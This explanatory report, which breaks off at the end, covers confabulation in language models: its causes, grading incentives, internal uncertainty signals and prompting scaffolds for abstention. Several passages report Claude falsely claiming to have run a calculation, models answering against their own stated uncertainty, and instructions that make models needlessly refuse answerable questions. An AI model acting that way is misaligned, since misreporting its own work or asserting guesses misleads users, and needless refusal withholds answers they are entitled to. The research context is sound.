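# Self-checking and uncertainty flagging as ways to reduce confabulation in language models

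## What confabulation is, why models guess, and how a remedy is scored

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The resulting systems answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes give a wrong date, name or book title in the same assured tone.

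Confabulation occurs when a model produces a specific, plausible, false statement without adequate support and presents it as fact. In an example from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular systems in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Either "I don't know" or "Production Guild of Great Britain" would have been a good answer.

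Some remedies use a scaffold, which consists of instructions, extra model calls or simple code added around a model without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). A scaffold may invite the model to decline to answer (abstention) or ask it to state how likely its answer is to be right (verbal confidence). It may also ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning (a consistency check). Most scaffolds then decide whether to let an answer through, so their success depends on whether the model carries usable information about its own reliability. A low error count isn't enough to show success, because a system can make few errors by rarely answering.

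### Confabulation and its neighbours

Most papers use the term "hallucination", but not all define it the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, defines them as any false information that a model outputs. The term "confabulation" is less common. This report uses the verb "confabulate" as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does, to mean generating a plausible but untrue response.

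Some researchers reserve "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, which change when someone asks again. In an example from OpenAI, a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all wrong. Other errors are stable. A model that has learned the strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago may give Chicago as his birthplace every time. Both errors are confabulations in the broad sense, but a consistency check might catch only the birthday error.

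Confabulation differs from a reasoning slip in that it concerns facts the model would have to remember. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, the question contained everything it needed. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models representing text as tokens rather than letters. The standard test for confabulation is the closed-book question, a factual question that the model must answer from memory, without search or documents.

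A model that is given a document to summarize can also fail by contradicting it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the common label "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts the source content, then extends it to output that contradicts the training data. This blurs a useful distinction, because a summary can be true of the world and unfaithful to the document, or the reverse. Checking whether a summary is faithful means comparing it with the document, which isn't possible for a closed-book answer because it has no source text.

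Deception requires a model to output something false in order to mislead, despite having better information. Finding that information inside the model is not enough to establish deception. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a model may encode the right answer internally and still generate a wrong one, with no sign of any purpose. In a borderline case reported by Anthropic, Claude was given the cosine of a large number to work out and sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in its internal activity. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term, meaning that the model produces an answer without caring whether it is true. A scaffold with access only to the text cannot tell these cases apart, and can at best withhold the answer.

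### Why pretraining produces guesses

Sentences that begin "X was born on" nearly always continue with a date. A model that has matched the statistics of its training text will therefore also produce a date, even if that text never gave X's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by relating text generation to a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid. The statements are an even mix of true ones and plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors), and invalid otherwise. When the sorter labels an error valid, the model has given that error a probability above the cut-off and will sometimes write it. They derive from this that the model's rate of false output is at least about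 twice the sorter's rate of mistakes.

If a person's birthday never occurs in the training text, nothing distinguishes the correct date from the other 364. The sorter does no better than chance, so its error rate is 50%, and twice that is 100%. A model that names a date will almost always name the wrong one.

Two corrections loosen the inequality. One is the ratio of valid to invalid answers, which is tiny for birthdays, and the other measures miscalibration. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, at the single cut-off. Pretraining pushes models towards this because a model that violated it could lower its training loss by a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

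The paper's best-known result is a lower bound on how often a pretrained model hallucinates about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. The rate is at least roughly the fraction of those facts that are singletons, meaning they appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Einstein's birthday and country capitals cause no trouble because they appear often, but a model may get a birthday wrong if it appears only in a single obituary.

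The singleton rate matters because it indicates how much is missing from the training data, not because the model forgets whatever it saw once. Alan Turing estimated the total probability of items missing from a sample as the share of the sample made up of items that appear only once. If a naturalist has caught many species only once, she should expect that there are many more she has not caught. Likewise, many birthdays that appear once in the data indicate many that do not appear at all, and the model must guess those. In the same idealised setting, Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

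The setting is idealised, though, because each question has one correct answer, drawn at random, and only one way of writing it. *Innovation* (2026) re-examines an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, and separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does. The rate is roughly the "missing mass", the probability of unseen statements, but with an error term that grows with the size of the training corpus. For a large enough corpus, the guarantee becomes empty unless one adds an assumption about how probability spreads over the unseen statements. Empirically, book and article references are an awkward case. They recur across web pages and CVs, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate cause,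 which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem applies to a calibrated model fresh from pretraining. Neither clean training data nor added examples of "I don't know" would eliminate confabulation in such a model. But the bound does not apply to a system that declines to answer when it lacks the fact, which is what matters most to anyone building a scaffold. For this reason, OpenAI lists "hallucinations are inevitable" among the misconceptions it wants to correct.

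### Why grading keeps them guessing

Later training reduces confabulation, but Kalai and colleagues attribute what remains largely to how developers score models. Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. Under that rule, a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and an abstention has none, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Of ten influential evaluations they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer containing hallucinations could receive.

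SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. Its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

A different scoring rule would reverse the order. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That figure is the abstention threshold, the probability of being right below which the model should decline to answer, and it rises with the penalty for an error. The paper proposes writing the scoring rule into the question so that the model can adjust.

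The arithmetic is indisputable, but the claim that leaderboards have shaped how models behave is a plausible inference. The experiments show what graders reward, but they don't include retraining a model under different grading. GPT-5-mini is a small counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, since OpenAI released it even though it declines to answer most SimpleQA questions despite the incentive to guess. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

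### What a scaffold has to work with

A scaffold can sort good answers from bad only if something about the model differs when it produces one rather than the other. Several groups have looked for this difference inside the network.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got every one wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many components, only a few of them active at once. Some components responded almost exclusively to known entities and others to unknown ones, and the same components did this for all four kinds of entity. Turning up the "unknown" component made the chat version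 of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous player. Turning up the "known" component made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a circuit that leads the model to say it has too little information is active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin because his name doesn't activate those features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error happens without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognising the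 name suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. That would make confabulation a particular risk for subjects the model only partly knows. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest study by number of models. It covers ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families, with an extension to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. Before the model writes anything, the researchers measure the margin between its strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". If one answerable and one unanswerable question are picked at random, the margin is larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time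 on average. But on 27% of unanswerable questions, the tendency to answer is still the stronger of the two.

They traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Components that promote an answer act earlier and build up a lead, which the later components that promote abstention often fail to overturn. A small classifier that reads these components made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points above the model's own margin, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components therefore contain information that the model doesn't use when it decides.

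This account is in tension with Anthropic's, in which refusal is the default and recognition has to suppress it. The models, methods and questions all differ, and nobody has yet reconciled the two accounts. Nguyen and colleagues also study only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary context. They do not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most closed-book confabulation.

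The evidence for those is less encouraging. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 factual queries to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and divided the wrong answers by cause. To do this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that a learned association with the subject had caused the error, while a small one meant that the answer had little to do with the subject. An error of the first kind is saying that Obama was born in Chicago because he is associated with the city.

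In Llama, detectors ranked an ungrounded error above a correct answer about 86% to 93% of the time. For errors that came from an association, they did so only 48% to 69% of the time, where 50% is chance. This suggests that the internal states reflect whether the model is recalling something but reveal little about whether what it recalls is true. Association errors were less common (1,406 against 7,381 ungrounded errors in Llama), but they were concentrated on popular subjects, which people ask about most. If the result carries over to larger models, self-checking will tend to miss association errors.

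Other findings also suggest that such signals exist but have limits. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier on the internal state of a web-browsing agent's model separated hallucinated actions from valid ones before the model had produced any output, with a score of 0.80 (0.5 is chance). Orgad and colleagues found that such classifiers do not transfer well between skills, so there is probably no single "truth" signal.

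It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the model itself rather than from the difficulty of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly, using either that model's internal state or another model's. On ordinary test sets, using the model's own state helped little or not at all. Two models are either both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions, so one model's difficulties predict another's. When only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own state helped by about 5% on factual questions but did not help on mathematics. Much of the apparent self-knowledge may therefore be knowledge of which questions are hard.

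Users of commercial models usually cannot read the models' internal states. A scaffold gets the text and sometimes the probabilities of individual tokens. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that these probabilities are useful for deciding when to abstain, but that they miss the errors the model makes confidently. Testing whether a scaffold's prompts can elicit more information than this requires a good scoring method.

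### Scoring a remedy: an invented example

In a hypothetical test, a model that must answer all 100 questions gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Three scaffolds each withhold some of these answers. Scaffold A withholds 32 wrong answers and 8 right ones, scaffold B withholds 20 of each, and scaffold C withholds 48 wrong and 42 right.

Coverage is the share of questions answered. The error rate among answers is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given, excluding abstentions. Two further measures cover the answers the model would have given without the scaffold. Error capture is the share of the wrong ones that the scaffold withholds, and correct-answer retention is the share of the correct ones that it lets through.

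| Scaffold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | Capture + retention − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| A | 42 | 18 | 60% | 30% | 64% | 84% | 0.48 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10% | 20% | 96% | 16% | 0.12 |

The last column gives Youden's J, which equals 1 when the scaffold withholds every wrong answer and no right one, and 0 when it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate. B scores 0, the score that would be expected if it had declined 40 questions at random.

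C has the lowest error rate, but it achieves this by discarding 42 of the 50 right answers, so a user who asks it 100 questions gets 8 correct replies. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, A scores 24 and C scores 6. C outscores A only when a wrong answer loses more than about 2.1 points. When a wrong answer loses more than 4 points, answering no questions at all scores higher than either.

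Real systems behave like C, as *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced its error rate among answers to 22.0%, the lowest of any method tested on that model. But coverage fell to 29.0% and retention to 46.8%, so the instruction removed more than half of the answers the model would have got right. A rule that let through only the answers with the highest verbal confidence had a higher error rate, 32.3%, but retained 82.2% of the right answers and scored 0.48 on the summary measure, compared with 0.35 for the instruction. With Llama 3 8B, the "I don't know" instruction reduced coverage to 0.2%.

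Calibration cannot replace these measures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, is perfectly calibrated. Such a model is useless unless something uses the confidence scores to withhold its answers.

### Three meanings of "hallucination rate"

Published hallucination rates are often not comparable, because researchers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Some divide by the number of questions answered, OpenAI divides by all questions, and others divide by the questions the model did not get right (wrong answers plus abstentions). The next table applies all three to the invented scaffolds and to the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report.

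| System | Wrong ÷ answered | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 30% | 18% | 31% |
| Scaffold B | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| Scaffold C | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57% | 21% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 77% | 97% |

GPT-5-mini's rate is 21% or 57%, depending on the convention. The convention also determines how the rate changes when a scaffold discards a correct answer. The rate rises, as it should, if the denominator is the number of answers given. It stays the same if the denominator is all questions, and it falls if the denominator is wrong answers plus abstentions, which makes needless abstention look like an improvement.

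The last convention probably explains two reported figures that cannot both be shares of all questions. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had 57% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If the model gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the 43% of questions it failed to get right, then about 40% of the answers it gave were wrong. That is still high, but far lower than the hallucination rate suggests if read as a share of all answers.

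### The forced guess, and fair comparisons

In a real test, unlike in the invented example, the answer a model would have given is unknown when it abstains, so "I don't know" may have replaced either a false answer or a correct one. Zong and colleagues address this with a two-stage protocol. The model first answers or declines under the scaffold. After every abstention, the experimenters ask again and require a best guess, which they grade but would never show to a user. Every question then has a graded answer, so error capture and retention can be calculated by counting.

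The figures from Kalai and colleagues allow a rough version of the same exercise. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost never declined to answer. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. If we treat the second run as the forced guesses, the model's ordinary abstentions prevented about 73% of its errors and kept about 73% of its correct answers, for a summary score near 0.46. GPT-5-mini had looked slightly worse than o4-mini by accuracy alone, but the forced run suggests that it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The estimate is loose because it compares totals from separate runs, not answers to individual questions.

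Forced guesses also have a weakness. The second request is a different prompt, and a model told to guess may give an answer it would not have volunteered. The forced guess is close to what the model would have said without the scaffold, but it may not be identical.

Even when the would-be answers are known, two scaffolds with different coverage are hard to compare. C scored 0.12 and A scored 0.48, but C answered only 10 of the 100 questions and could score at most 0.20, while A answered 60 and could reach 0.80. Each achieved 60% of what its coverage allowed. C's signal may track the model's reliability just as well as A's but with far too strict a threshold, in which case only the threshold needs to change. To find out, one can compare the scaffolds at equal coverage by ranking each one's answers by its own signal, accepting the same number of top-ranked answers from each, and counting the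 errors. Zong and colleagues do this for the methods that produce a score. A bare instruction to say "I don't know" produces no score, so its coverage depends on how often the model happens to abstain.

A fair comparison also gives the baseline the same amount of computation. The scaffold that Kalai and colleagues test generates two answers and then asks the model whether they agree. This takes three calls where the plain model makes one, and they state that they did not equalise the computation used. A developer could have used the extra computation for longer reasoning or a bigger model. Without an equal baseline, any improvement may come entirely from the additional computation rather than the scaffold's design.

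## Telling the model it may decline and what an error costs

The simplest scaffold is a few extra words in the prompt. A developer can permit the model to say "I don't know", show it examples of declining, set a probability below which it should decline, or state how many points each outcome earns. Some researchers also remind the model of the standards people expect of one another when they state something as fact. All of this fits in a single call and needs no access to the model's internals.

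### Permission to say "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues tested the instruction "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" It made GPT-5 mini's answers on PopQA more reliable but left most questions unanswered. Per 100 questions, the model went from about 45 right and 52 wrong answers to 23 right and 6 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the score rises from about −6 to +16. A user who can easily check answers may still prefer the model without the instruction.

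The effect varies widely between models. Llama 3 8B answered almost none of the questions, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of them, and its error rate fell from 44.4% to 32.5%. The effect is also smaller on harder questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a later version of SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of the questions and got 82% of those wrong, compared with 87% when it answered everything.

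The experiment's prompt format may inflate the abstention figures. The evaluation has two stages, but the printed prompts ask for both in one reply, so a model that says "I don't know" must still give its best guess. It might decline less often in a product where "I don't know" ended the reply.

The exact wording also strongly affects how often models decline. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (three training stages of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt stated a scoring rule under which the models should have declined when less than 75% certain, and they declined 20% of the time on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. The models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when forced to answer, so the added line must have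 suppressed most of their correct answers.

Even so, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model all tended to decline the questions on which their confidence was low. The researchers turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test. They first measured each model's confidence with no way to decline, then added a fifth option for abstaining, with the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry". Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the other predictors tested, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text.

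To test whether confidence caused the abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They took the difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it while the model worked on new questions. Gemma then abstained less often, and it abstained more often when they subtracted the difference. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it chose the fifth option only 4% of the time. Models that are allowed to abstain therefore seem to use a real signal of uncertainty, but the level of uncertainty at which each model abstains is unpredictable.

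Worked examples can also show a model when to decline. The developer puts a few sample questions before the real one, answering some and declining others, to show both how to decline and what kind of question calls for it. The developer needs to choose the mix carefully, because a model might copy the proportion of refusals instead of the judgement behind them. Zong and colleagues, Moon, and Kumaran and colleagues all relied on instructions, so their results can't be used to estimate what examples would add.

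### From a penalty to a threshold

"If you truly don't know" leaves open how sure the model has to be. A scoring rule settles this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). That fraction is the abstention threshold.

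| Penalty for an error (L) | Abstention threshold | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a score equal to the threshold for abstaining. If abstaining scores 0.75 points, guessing has a higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, the same cutoff as with a penalty of 3. They chose this version for their experiments because they consider it easier to understand.

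Some prompts both allow the model to decline and state the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns g, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (b + g)/(a + b). This threshold can be used to compare prompts that look unrelated. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models four-option questions under four scoring rules, all of which gave zero points for a refusal. Under two of the rules, an error lost eight or four times what a right answer gained, so the thresholds were 89% and 80%. The other two reversed these ratios, which lowered the thresholds to 11% and 20%. Refusing never makes sense under these lower thresholds, because a random pick from four options is right 25% of the time.

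According to Moon, who reviews that study, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but still deviated from the policy that would maximise their score. They made better choices when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. If a prompt states only the payoffs, the model has to do all three at once.

### Adding payoffs and norms of assertion

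In their I-CALM method, Zong and colleagues use a single prompt to ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 and to tell it the payoffs, which are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". By the formula above, the threshold is 70%, though this figure is not included in the prompt.

The third element is a short list of norms, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The list draws on a philosophical debate about when a person is entitled to assert something. In Timothy Williamson's influential account, people should assert only what they know. On that view, stating a guess as fact breaks the rule even if the guess turns out to be right.

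The strongest baseline used no payoffs or norms. It ranked answers by verbal confidence and accepted as many as I-CALM did. The table gives the PopQA results, with Youden's J as the summary score.

| Model | Coverage of both methods | Error rate, plain question | Error rate, confidence ranking | Error rate, I-CALM | Summary score, confidence ranking | Summary score, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
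| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53.3% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44.4% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68.3% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 28.7% in the summary score over the strongest competitor. Most of that average comes from a 78% gain for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The score was 16% higher for Gemini and 8% lower for GPT-5 mini. A developer using GPT-5 mini would have done slightly better to ask for a confidence score and apply a cut-off.

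I-CALM's advantage over plain permission also depends on the penalty for an error. With GPT-5 mini, both score about +16 per 100 questions if an error loses one point, because I-CALM's extra wrong answers cancel out its extra right ones. If an error loses three points, plain permission scores about +3 and I-CALM about −24. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to I-CALM because its prompt announced a penalty of one point.

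To see what each element contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time, again with GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without norms | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Without the request for confidence, the model declined three quarters of the questions, about as many as when it was simply told it could decline. This is plausibly because a model that can give an uncertain answer a low confidence score is less likely to withhold it. Removing the payoffs or the norms led the model to answer more questions but make more errors.

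Zong and colleagues take the lower summary scores as evidence that all three elements help the model decline the right questions. But the summary score depends on coverage, which changes from row to row. The paper also plots the error rate against the abstention rate for every GPT-5 mini configuration, and the points lie close to a single curve. This suggests that payoffs and norms mostly change how often this model declines and do less to improve its choice of which questions to decline.

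The evidence for the norms is stronger with Gemini and Llama, where adding them produced the largest single improvement. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and test set, the full prompt had a higher summary score than both reduced versions, one without the norms and one without either the norms or the reward for abstaining. No single principle explained the whole effect.

On SimpleQA Verified, however, I-CALM barely helped GPT-5 mini. The model withheld about a quarter of its answers, but the error rate fell only from 87.3% to 87.1%. The confidence ranking had a slightly lower error rate, 84.6%, at the same coverage. When nearly all of a model's candidate answers are wrong, withholding a quarter of them can't make the rest reliable.

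### Changing the size of the stakes

If models weighed the payoffs, changing the numbers should change how often they decline. Zong and colleagues varied both the penalty and the reward for abstaining, this time without the norms. The table shows GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA, with each scoring rule's implied threshold in brackets.

| Penalty for an error | No reward for abstaining | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.4 | Reward 0.6 | Reward 0.8 |
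|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% (0%) | 77% (20%) | 76% (40%) | 74% (60%) | 74% (80%) |
| 1 | 85% (50%) | 69% (60%) | 69% (70%) | 68% (80%) | 65% (90%) |

Introducing a small reward for abstaining reduced coverage by 11 points in the first row and 16 in the second. Quadrupling the reward reduced it by only another 3 or 4 points, even though the threshold in the first row rose from 20% to 80%. Without a reward, the penalty for errors reduced coverage by 3 points. Adding a reward therefore reduced coverage more than increasing the reward or penalizing errors did.

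Extreme payoffs gave a similar result. The researchers started from the usual +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. When they raised the penalty to 100, which lifts the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, error capture barely changed, going from 48% to 47%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40, error capture rose to 78%. Abstaining then always scores higher than answering, since a correct answer earns only 1 point, yet the model still let through 68% of its correct answers. It therefore responded to the large reward without consistently choosing the higher-scoring option.

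Models responded even less in a broader test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used an evaluation called RiskEval to test ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard, expert-written questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). The prompt addressed the model as "a careful expert test-taker" and stated the scoring: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty varied from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence threshold for answering ranged from 9% to 99%.

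Abstention rates barely changed. The models' stated confidence also stayed about the same, so higher stakes hadn't made their self-assessment worse. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference either.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had found much the same with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked for the answer that would maximise the expected score. Whatever the penalty, the models almost never abstained on GSM8K and never abstained on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. Their error rates on MedQA ranged from 6% to 36%.

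GPQA was an exception. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of its questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek's V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models declined more often with the penalty, but still far too rarely, since a penalty of 100 justifies answering only at 99% certainty.

One of their transcripts shows DeepSeek's V3 answering a GSM8K problem that left out how much one person's salary had risen. V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous, mentioned the five-point penalty, and said the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a wrong figure anyway.

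### Stating the threshold itself

Kalai and colleagues got a clearer response. They call a question "open rubric" if it comes with its scoring rule, and they added such rules to SimpleQA. Moon reproduces the wording. For a threshold of 75%, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and then gives the credit for abstaining, so the model doesn't have to derive the threshold from the payoffs.

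They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The next table shows the effect of the rule alone. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
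|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Without the rule, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and about 44% wrong, so its net score was close to zero. Stating the rule added 13 points per 100 questions and required only the extra words. A prompt can also encourage a model to answer more often. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which suggests that it had been declining some questions it could have got right.

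The models adjusted in the right direction but were still overconfident and didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a system that never answered would have scored higher.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in their wording, questions and models, and no study varies all three together. A few partial comparisons help narrow down the explanation.

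Wang and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues used prompts that stated a penalty for errors and gave nothing for declining, whereas Kalai and colleagues offered credit for declining. GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA fell mainly when the prompt offered a reward, which fits the idea that this difference in prompts explains the difference in results. But Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test with penalties instead of rewards and report similar performance, so it can't be the whole explanation.

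A more likely factor is whether the prompt states the threshold. RiskEval's prompts never mentioned it, and the penalty prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* gave only the payoffs. Kumaran and colleagues told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the rating fell below a stated threshold. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but they followed the instruction only loosely. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, when a random pick among the four options would have been right 25% of the time.

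The type of question also matters, but the results don't divide neatly between recall and reasoning. Models responded to stated thresholds on SimpleQA, which tests recall, and mostly ignored penalties on GSM8K, which tests reasoning. But GSM8K is a weak test of abstention because most models get nearly all of it right and have little reason to decline at moderate penalties. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern on two other tests. It increased its abstention on GPQA, which requires difficult scientific reasoning, and never abstained on MedQA, which relies heavily on memorised medical knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this difference to difficulty, suggesting that models can detect their uncertainty more easily on harder questions.

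The best evidence that the choice of model matters comes from Moon, who used Kalai and colleagues' rule word for word. On SimpleQA Verified, none of the four finished open models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas the four frontier models had done so on SimpleQA. On Moon's main set of recall questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, or by 0.8 points when the "I abstain" line was added. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one.

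Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. Moon also showed the small models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the scoring rule. The models only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Model size or quality isn't the whole explanation either, since GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B responded to thresholds in the multiple-choice test. GPT-5 mini offers another comparison because it appears in several of the studies. Told that only correct answers count, it almost stopped declining SimpleQA questions. Offered a small reward for abstaining, it declined more of PopQA, yet it hardly reacted to the size of the penalty in RiskEval. (The appendix of Zong and colleagues gives "gpt-5.5" as the access name for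 their GPT-5 mini, which may be a slip but weakens the comparison.)

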